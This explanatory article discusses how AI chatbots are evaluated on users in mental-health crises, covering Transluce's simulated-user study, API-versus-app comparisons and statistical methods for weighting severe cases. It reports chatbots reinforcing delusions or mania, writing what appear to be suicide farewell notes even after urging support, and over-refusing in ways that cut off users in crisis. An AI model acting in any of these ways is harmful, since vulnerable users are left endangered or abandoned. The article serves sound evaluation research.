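Transluce created 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult edge cases. Each model variant had roughly 650 conversations with only these users, averaging about 20 messages each. If every variant talked with every user equally often, each pair had about four conversations.

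Automated judges graded the models on 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts from organizations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Half of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other half, whose effects are less clear, during the evaluation. One of these is helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

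### How real conversations shaped the simulated users

According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make the simulated users more like real ones. It also released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk with ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

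Transluce presents the data as a way to improve realism, but the data includes so many edge cases that the test cannot have the same mix of users as ordinary conversations. Simulated manic users could write exactly as manic people do and still be far more common in the test than in real traffic.

The companies have enough severe cases to study the real mix of users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the rates OpenAI estimated that month, about 560,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 1.2 million would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

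However, the companies' scans may have missed people who concealed their distress. If so, the patterns would leave those people out, and simulated users based on the patterns might be too open about their distress. The same verification bias affects audits of flagged conversations, and here it could enter the test before any chatbot had answered.

### Older and newer models

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

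Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of these conversations, so the overall improvement is a poor guide to how safe any one of them is. The improvement was also less consistent in DelusionEval, where models had to continue conversations that had already gone wrong.

Newer models connected users to human support more often than older ones, but they may still not do so reliably. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research published in October in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

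### When the user asks for help with a task

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested that the writing was about the user's own suicide. They rarely gave practical help with preparing for death, and when they did, the user had often asked for something like a farewell note.

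These results suggest that how explicit users are can affect the models' responses more than how severe their condition is. Someone writing a farewell note may be in more immediate danger than someone who openly describes a passive wish to be dead, yet the models seem to handle the open statement better. The Mpathic role plays that Axios reported on suggest the same thing.

But the task itself may be part of the problem. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests. Axios also reports that models complied even when the distress should have been apparent, and that they increasingly mix helpful and harmful behavior in a single reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the note anyway. Such a model has probably detected the danger, so better detection alone would not fix the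 failure.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the same simulated user, at the same level of risk, either state the danger or only hint at it, and either ask for a piece of writing or just talk. If models failed mainly when the user hinted, the problem would be recognizing the danger. If they also failed when the user stated the danger and asked for writing, they would be putting the task ahead of the user's safety.

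The scoring rule also matters because some replies combine harmful content with a safety message. Older models were more likely to produce harmful content without any safety message. If a test passed every reply containing a hotline number, newer models would score much better even if they produced just as much harmful content. Transluce grades each behavior separately, which makes this error easier to avoid.

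Refusing all such writing would be over-refusal. How often a model would refuse a novelist's request cannot be inferred from results for users in crisis. Measuring that would require pairs of similar requests, one from a user at risk and one from a user who is safe.

### Developer access and consumer apps

Most researchers test models through an API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Consumer apps may respond differently, for example because they can send sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study these differences. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API, apart from the apps' banners with crisis resources.

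That finding is about models in general, and individual models can differ, as Fable 5.1 did when Anthropic added the claude.ai system prompt.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton audit, compared the two routes directly for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers used 14 opening messages, five about mania or psychosis, five about conspiracy theories and four about other topics. The language model Kimi K2 simulated the user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for positive behaviors, such as pushing back, and negative ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. The table shows the average intensity per turn, with standard errors in parentheses.

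| Model and interface | All negative behaviors | Delusion reinforcement | All positive behaviors | Referral to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 6.59 (0.84) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 3.57 (0.71) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 1.02 (0.40) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.06 (0.25) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

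GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, but the difference in negative behaviors was less than half its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The GPT-5 result is consistent with Transluce's finding that apps are not generally safer.

Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because they were no longer available in consumer apps, and it warns that they may have behaved differently in the apps. In the Princeton audit, the intensity of delusion reinforcement fell by 85% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 through the API but by 70% in the app. If the same was true in Transluce's test, its comparison of old and new models exaggerates the improvement that ChatGPT users experienced, although that improvement would still be large.

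The audit is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The two graders' ratings of individual behaviors correlated at only 0.41, though the main results held with either grader. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so even the app tests did not measure how memory affects a returning user.

GPT-4o's behavior in the app also varied by topic. It showed more positive than negative behavior in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but more negative than positive behavior in all five about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o may have responded better when the signs of illness were more obvious, though ten conversations are too few to be confident.

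#### Larger differences for riskier questions

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for apps in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*. In February and March 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each through both the app and the API. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. Across all the questions, the models answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% of the time in the apps.

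| Level of risk | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% | 31.7 points |
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% | 20.2 points |
| All five levels | 77.4% | 62.2% | 15.2 points |

If each level had six questions, the average difference at the three lower levels was only about 8 points. A test made up of low-risk questions would have missed most of the difference between the products. The mix of cases can distort comparisons between interfaces as well as between chatbots.

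These results do not necessarily contradict Transluce's. Cantor and colleagues asked single questions and counted direct answers, while Transluce simulated whole conversations and graded many behaviors. An app's filters could block a single dangerous question but do little about a delusion that develops over 20 messages. The two studies also tested different sets of models.

#### Why testing the wrong product is a separate error

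Testing through the API instead of the app changes the pass rates themselves, as the answer format did in the ChatGPT Health study, so reweighting API results cannot show how the app would have responded. The error could also go in either direction, since GPT-4o did worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 did about the same in both.

The API is the wrong product to test if the users of interest are people who use ChatGPT's own app. For people who use another company's companion or counseling app that runs on an OpenAI model, the API results may be closer to what they experience than results from ChatGPT would be, because those apps may lack ChatGPT's own safeguards.

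Even when researchers test the right product, its behavior can later change. The Princeton researchers compared their October 2025 API results with those from August, when SpiralBench, the project whose method they had adapted, ran the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October it showed more positive than negative, although the API still listed it under the same name. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI probably updated GPT-5, and that autumn it reported large improvements in handling psychosis and mania.

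### What the rates can and cannot estimate

Newer models reinforced delusions or mania 2% to 36% of the time with Transluce's simulated users. This range is not an estimate of how often they do so with real users, or even with those who have psychosis.

Suppose a model reinforces delusions in 30% of conversations with edge-case users and 5% of conversations with more typical ones. If edge cases make up 80% of the test, the reported rate is 25%. If they make up 10% of real conversations with people who have delusions, the true rate is 7.5%. The test would overstate the rate by less if the edge cases were only slightly harder, and would understate it if the model did better with them, perhaps because it had learned to respond well to the difficult cases that researchers like to write.

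The overall rate does limit how badly a model can have done with any one group in the test:

highest possible failure rate in a stratum = overall failure rate / share of the stratum

If a quarter of the conversations used to calculate the rate involved manic users, a model that failed in 2% of all conversations failed in at most 8% of those with manic users, but a model that failed in 36% could have failed in every one of them. A very low average therefore gives some reassurance about each sizable group, but a model with a moderate average could still have failed completely with one of them.

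Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates because every model was tested on the same set of users. They still depend on the mix of users when two models fail with different users, as chatbots A and B do. Only an extreme change in the mix could reverse the order of models with rates of 2% and 69%, but a much smaller change could reverse the order of two recent models with rates of 20% and 25%.

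Transluce's second released dataset, SimMH-Chat, contains the transcripts, more than a million judging results, the descriptions of the simulated users and the grading rubrics. Anyone can use it to calculate a separate failure rate for each user or group of users and then weight those rates differently. MHUsage might help in choosing the weights if its categories can be matched to the simulated users.

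The result would still be approximate. MHUsage covers only ChatGPT and Claude, and only the conversations that the companies' scans recognized. Some groups may include very few of the 157 users, and giving those groups more weight would also magnify chance differences. Reweighting cannot compensate for a missing group, nor can it correct a group's failure rate if the edge cases in that group are harder than its typical members.

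### The companies' involvement

Transluce needed the companies' help to get data on real conversations and to make the comparison with consumer apps. It signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and published a template of the agreements. It also published a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, describing the conditions of the evaluation and how they might affect its independence, access and transparency. Transluce says it builds its technology with philanthropic funding.

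An evaluator that depends on companies for access may still hesitate to offend them, whoever pays for its work. The public transcripts are a useful safeguard because critics can regrade them, but critics cannot check the companies' scans this way because they have no access to the original chats. The partnership may also have made the test more realistic for some products than others. The simulated users are based on ChatGPT and Claude conversations, and people who talk with Grok or DeepSeek may write differently.

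OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work underway. Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they can improve. Schwettmann said Transluce planned to open-source its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. Publishing the simulated users and rubrics lets other researchers find mistakes in them, but it also lets developers train their models on them. Future models could then score well with these 157 simulated users without becoming as safe for other users, so later evaluations will need some simulated users that Transluce keeps private.

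## How to compose and weight a test set so that severe cases count

Readers can reweight Transluce's published results, but only for groups that the test already covers with enough simulated users. Designers of a new test can decide in advance which groups to include, how many cases each gets and how to combine the results. Survey statistics offers methods for most of these decisions, but not for deciding how much worse it is to fail a severely ill user than an ordinary one. Designers have to make that judgment themselves and publish it.

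### Defining the strata

Designers should define strata by both severity and explicitness, since a chatbot may respond well to an open emergency and badly to a concealed one. Three levels of severity and two of explicitness make six strata. A test of suicide, psychosis and mania needs six strata for each condition, because a chatbot's performance can vary by condition.

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point to the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives clinicians a common language for levels of suicide risk. They also warn that a person can move toward a crisis and back within a single conversation. Test designers therefore need a rule for conversations in which the risk changes, such as classifying each by the highest level it reaches.

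Experts will disagree about some cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, a test of AI systems' medical advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted an error as severe only if all three physicians who rated it agreed. Otherwise they moved it down one level. This keeps doubtful cases out of the severe category, but in a chatbot test it could put the users who are hardest to assess into a milder stratum. Giving disputed cases their own stratum would avoid this. It would also be better than dropping them, which usually inflates measured accuracy.

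The test also needs users who are not severely ill but resemble those who are. A suicide test might include a student writing about suicide rates. A psychosis test could include someone whose former partner really is following them, and a mania test could include someone excited about a sound business plan. Ideally, each severe case has a counterpart of this kind who uses similar words.

Including users without suicide risk in a test set achieves little if their conversations don't affect the score. Belli and colleagues exclude conversations in which the judge model detects no risk, so a chatbot could send every VERA-MH persona who has no suicide risk to a crisis line without lowering its score.

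### How many cases each stratum needs

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* (August 2026) recommends covering several levels of severity so that designers can report results for each. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test and 1,000 for a simpler single-turn one.

Those totals are too small if they have to be split among the strata. Splitting 100 conversations among six strata would leave about 17 in each, and a chatbot that passed all 17 could still have a failure rate of up to 16%. Anthropic's own longer suicide test falls short of this advice, with only about 50 conversations and no results by level of risk.

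Adding variants of the same case doesn't make up for having too few severe cases, as the ChatGPT Health study showed. Wu and colleagues' test has 1,100 tasks, made from 100 cases in 11 versions each. Results for versions of the same case were so similar that the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent tasks.

A better way to set the minimum number of severe cases is to start from the decision the test has to support. Suppose a chatbot must show, with 95% confidence, that it fails fewer than 10% of severely ill users. To pass, it can fail at most one of 50 severe cases, or 12 of 200. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 5%, half the limit, would have only a 28% chance of passing with 50 cases but about an 80% chance with 200.

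### Oversampling and reweighting

In an invented example, a company's chatbot has a million conversations in a month. It fails in 1% of the ordinary conversations, which make up 99.5% of the total, in 5% of those involving moderate danger (0.4% of the total), and in 20% of those involving severe danger (0.1%). A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about one severe case, so the company instead takes a random sample from each group, or stratum.

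| Stratum | Conversations | Test cases | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Conversations per test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 995,000 | 600 | 6 | 1% (0.5% to 2.2%) | 1,658 |
| Moderate | 4,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% (2.7% to 9.0%) | 20 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% (15.0% to 26.1%) | 5 |

The chatbot failed 56 of the 1,000 test cases, but 5.6% is not its failure rate in real traffic, because the test includes far too many severe cases. To correct for this, the company weights each case by the inverse of its sampling probability:

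estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × sum over failed cases of (1 / π)

Here N is the number of conversations in the traffic and π is the probability that the sample includes a given conversation. Each severe failure stands for five conversations, and each ordinary failure for 1,658. The weighted total is 10,350 failures in a million conversations, or 1.04%. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If N is unknown, they can instead divide the weighted total by the sum of 1/π over all tested cases. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this version to language models for code.

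The company can sample this way only if it can find the severe conversations. Any that its classifier misses end up in the ordinary stratum, which is another reason to audit unflagged traffic. Simulated users have no sampling probabilities, so their designers have to base the weights on estimates of how common each kind of user is.

As in the first section, the failure rate of the severe stratum also depends on its mix of explicit and concealed cases. The share of severe users who conceal their danger is probably the hardest figure to estimate, so the company should report the two kinds of case separately.

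### Adding harm weights

Reweighting test results to match real traffic gives an accurate average failure rate, but severe cases barely affect it. If the chatbot's failure rate with severely ill users doubled from 20% to 40%, its traffic-weighted failure rate would rise only from 1.04% to 1.06%.

A harm-weighted index also counts how bad each failure is:

harm-weighted index = sum over strata of (share of traffic × failure rate × harm weight)

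Suppose a failure has a weight of 1 in an ordinary conversation, 10 in a moderate one and 100 in a severe one.

| Stratum | Share × failure rate | Harm weight | Contribution to index | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00995 | 1 | 0.00995 | 31% |
| Moderate | 0.00020 | 10 | 0.00200 | 6% |
| Severe | 0.00020 | 100 | 0.02000 | 63% |
| Total | 0.01035 | | 0.03195 | 100% |

The index is about 0.032, and doubling the severe failure rate raises it to 0.052. But it would also rise to 0.052 if the estimated share of severe conversations doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, even with no change in the chatbot. Estimates of such small shares are uncertain, so a company comparing two versions of a chatbot should use the same traffic shares for both.

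### Dividing a fixed number of cases

The 600, 200 and 200 cases in the example were a judgment. Neyman allocation, a rule from the 1930s, gives the division that makes an estimate as precise as possible for a fixed number of cases. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, the number of cases in each stratum should be proportional to:

N_h × S_h

N_h is the stratum's size, and S_h is the standard deviation of the results within it. For pass-or-fail results with failure rate p, S_h is √(p × (1 − p)), so a stratum needs more cases when it is larger or its results vary more. To make the harm-weighted index as precise as possible, the designer also multiplies N_h × S_h by the stratum's harm weight.

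| Division of 1,000 cases | Ordinary | Moderate | Severe | Standard error of failure rate | Standard error of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 995 | 4 | 1 | 0.32 points | 0.040 |
| Neyman, for the failure rate | 987 | 9 | 4 | 0.32 points | 0.020 |
| Neyman, for the index | 670 | 59 | 271 | 0.38 points | 0.0047 |
| The plan above | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0.40 points | 0.0050 |

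Neyman allocation for the overall failure rate includes only four cases from severely ill users, because their conversations barely affect that rate. If one of the four failed, the true failure rate for these users could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. A designer who applies the rule without harm weights will therefore get an efficient estimate of a rate that barely reflects the users of most concern.

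In a random sample, severe strata are too small and noisy to carry so much weight in a score. The index's standard error there is 0.040, which is larger than the index itself. Oversampling severe cases mostly solves the problem. In the plan above, the severe stratum contributes only about a third of the index's variance, and the ordinary stratum contributes most of the rest. The plan is also nearly as precise as the best possible one, and it gives a usable result for each stratum.

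Neyman allocation is also hard to apply because it depends on failure rates that nobody knows before the test. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model to estimate the spread of results. They had it answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning, and drew more test cases from the groups with more variation. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers for the same precision. A program could check the answers to their questions, so the savings may differ for conversations about mental health.

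Liu and colleagues also tried setting each question's sampling probability by the weaker model's uncertainty, but this did no better than random sampling. Some questions that were easy for the weaker model were hard for the model under test. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so they got very large weights when they were. A company that samples conversations by classifier score could have the same problem with concealed cases, so broad strata are probably safer.

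*TS-Neyman* updates the allocation as results come in. In a safety test, a simple version could stop sampling the severe stratum if the first few cases there all passed, because their estimated spread would be zero. Setting a minimum number of cases for each stratum prevents this. It does not bias the overall estimate, since Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased for any allocation that gives every stratum at least one case.

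### Four ways to summarize the results

Besides the traffic-weighted rate and the harm-weighted index, a designer can report the worst stratum's score or set a minimum standard that every stratum must meet. The table compares the chatbot from the example, here called chatbot C, with two others. The minimum standard is a failure rate below 2% in ordinary conversations and below 10% in the other two strata.

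| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D | Chatbot E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations failed | 1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Moderate cases failed | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Severe cases failed | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| Traffic-weighted failure rate | 1.04% | **0.56%** | 4.00% |
| Harm-weighted index | **0.032** | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| Failure rate in the worst stratum | 20% | 40% | **4%** |
| Meets the minimum standard | No | No | No |

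A different chatbot scores best on each of the first three summaries, and no chatbot meets the minimum standard. The results differ because the summaries measure different things.

| Summary | Question it answers | How it can mislead | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-weighted rate | How often does the chatbot fail in an average conversation? | It barely changes when severe failures increase | Improve only ordinary conversations |
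| Harm-weighted index | How much harm do the failures do in total? | It depends on debatable weights and uncertain traffic shares | Choose the weights after seeing the results |
| Worst-stratum score | How does the chatbot do with the group it serves worst? | It ignores the group's size and exaggerates chance differences | Merge a weak stratum with a strong one |
| Minimum standard | Is the chatbot unacceptable for any group? | A near miss and a disaster both count as failing | Argue for easy limits, then aim just inside them |

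Chance can make the worst stratum look worse than it is. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 10% in each of ten strata, and the test has 50 cases per stratum. On average, the worst stratum will show a failure rate of about 17% by chance alone. With 200 cases per stratum, it would show about 13%. Designers should therefore publish the worst stratum's uncertainty interval and retest that stratum with new cases before concluding that the chatbot has a particular weakness there.

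Minimum standards can instead reject chatbots that meet them, if passing requires statistical confidence that the failure rate is within the limit. A chatbot with half the permitted failure rate passes a 200-case stratum about 80% of the time, but passes six such strata only about a quarter of the time. Accepting any observed rate within the limit would be more lenient, but then a chatbot with a true failure rate of 12% among severely ill users would meet a 10% limit more than one time in five. Larger strata reduce both errors.

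A minimum standard for the severe strata seems the best basis for deciding whether to release a chatbot, because good results in other strata can't compensate for a failure in these. The index is more useful for comparing versions that have already met the standard. Readers still need a table of every stratum's failure rate and interval so they can apply their own weights.

Developers can also raise any of these scores by training on the test, for example on Transluce's published simulated users. VERA-MH creates new conversations for each run, but Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could still tune a model to the test's fixed personas. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave two models the answers to the public cases. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private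 ones. None of the models in the main study showed that pattern.

### Who decides the harm weights

Harm weights and the traffic-weighted rate both depend on value judgments. Under the traffic-weighted rate, a clumsy answer about a recipe counts as much as a missed suicide plan. Critics may object that a safety score should not depend on harm weights, but publishing the weights at least lets readers see the judgment behind the score. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) argues that designers should justify their weights and show that a good score on one measure can't undermine the overall safety judgment.

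US hospitals already have an official index of this kind, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025). It multiplies a volume weight for how common each complication is by a harm weight for how bad its consequences are. Pressure ulcers have 2.8 times the volume weight and 2.2 times the harm weight of lungs accidentally punctured during treatment, so they count about 6.2 times as much.

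The agency based the harm weights partly on two years of insurance claims, which it used to estimate how much each complication raises the chance of outcomes such as readmission. It then weighted each outcome by how undesirable it is from the patient's perspective. *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the Revised AHRQ Patient Safety* (Zrelak, Utter and McDonald, 2022) describes how the index came to reflect patients' preferences. Chatbot companies have no comparable record of what happens to users after a bad answer, but they could ask patients and families which failures they consider worst.

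In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a committee of clinicians and technical experts agreed on weights from 1 to 5 for 30 criteria, according to clinical risk. The six models tested scored an average of 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on the rest. MedGPT ranked first at every level of risk, so different weights would not have changed the winner. If they could have, it would be a serious concern, because the company that owns MedGPT employs the lead author.

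Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of models, so the weights are not an estimate of how much worse a severe error is. A stable ranking is useful, but it can still reflect the wrong priorities, since weights that ignored severe errors might also produce one.

These weights would be too small for ordinary chatbot traffic. Both benchmarks consist of medical questions that the researchers selected, so serious cases are already common in them. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, severe cases would supply only 9% of chatbot C's index. Designers therefore can't reuse harm weights from another test without considering how common severe cases are in each test.

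The vendor Mpathic gives more weight to higher-risk scenarios when it scores chatbots on mental health conversations. Its announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026), describes mPACT, the set of clinician-designed tests that includes the suicide role plays mentioned earlier. Clinicians grade the responses. The announcement does not give the weights, so readers can't tell how much they affect the ranking.

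On suicide risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best composite score for safety and clinical helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses. A customer who cares mainly about preventing harm might therefore not choose the overall winner. Axios reports that leading labs pay Mpathic to help improve their models' behavior, so Mpathic has a financial interest in its relationship with the companies it tests. Mpathic says it applies the same standards regardless of commercial relationships.

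An independent body could choose the weights instead. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people, including AI company staff, clinicians and people with experience of suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. Participants wanted an industry-wide benchmark and suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversation data for researchers. That third party could also estimate the traffic shares needed for a harm-weighted index.

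#### Testing a range of weights

People will still disagree about the weights, so designers should show whether the disagreement matters. For the three invented chatbots, the ordinary weight stays at 1 and the moderate weight at 10, and only the severe weight varies.

| Weight of a severe failure | Chatbot with the lowest index |
|---|---|
| Below about 25 | D |
| About 25 to 184 | C |
| Above about 184 | E |

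Someone who thinks a severe failure is 50 times as bad as an ordinary one and someone who thinks it is 150 times as bad would both choose chatbot C. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of them would set the weight below 25 or above 184. Publishing this range before choosing a weight also makes it harder for a designer to pick one that favors a particular chatbot.

This analysis treats the failure rates as exact. Designers should repeat it over the plausible failure rates for each stratum, because a chatbot that wins only with a favorable weight and a lucky sample is not clearly better.

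### Over-refusal

A score driven by crises could reward a chatbot for treating every user as if they were in crisis. A chatbot that answers every message with a crisis line number is useless, but if the index counts only harmful content, it scores close to zero, better than any of the three above. Counting each needless referral as an ordinary failure raises its index to about 1, roughly 30 times chatbot C's.

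Counting over-refusal in the index prevents the most obvious abuse but hides a trade-off. Suppose an update halves chatbot C's severe failures from 20% to 10% but makes it send needless crisis messages in another 1% of ordinary conversations. The two changes almost cancel out in the index. In a million conversations, the update prevents 100 severe failures and adds 9,950 needless messages. Many people would accept this, since a needless message is often only an annoyance, but others might worry that users who see frequent false alarms would learn to ignore the real ones.

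Over-refusal should therefore be scored separately. In its guidance, Anthropic treats it as a separate failure and criticizes tests that measure only harmful answers or only refusals. A test designer can report one over-refusal score for ordinary requests and another for safe users who resemble those in danger, and set a maximum for each.

Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. Designers of mental health tests could check their scoring rule in a similar way by including an imaginary chatbot that always refuses and another that always sends a crisis number. If either ranked near the top, the designers would know that the rule rewards caution too much.

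Refusal can also harm the severely ill users it is supposed to protect. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may abandon someone in crisis. They cite a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues, in which the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite users to keep talking as the users showed more signs of suicide risk. Morrin adds that early or imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, and that people who call crisis lines often improve while they remain in contact. This evidence is indirect, since none of it measures what happens after a chatbot refuses, but it is still a good reason to rate an abrupt refusal poorly when the user is severely ill, even if the reply contains a crisis number.
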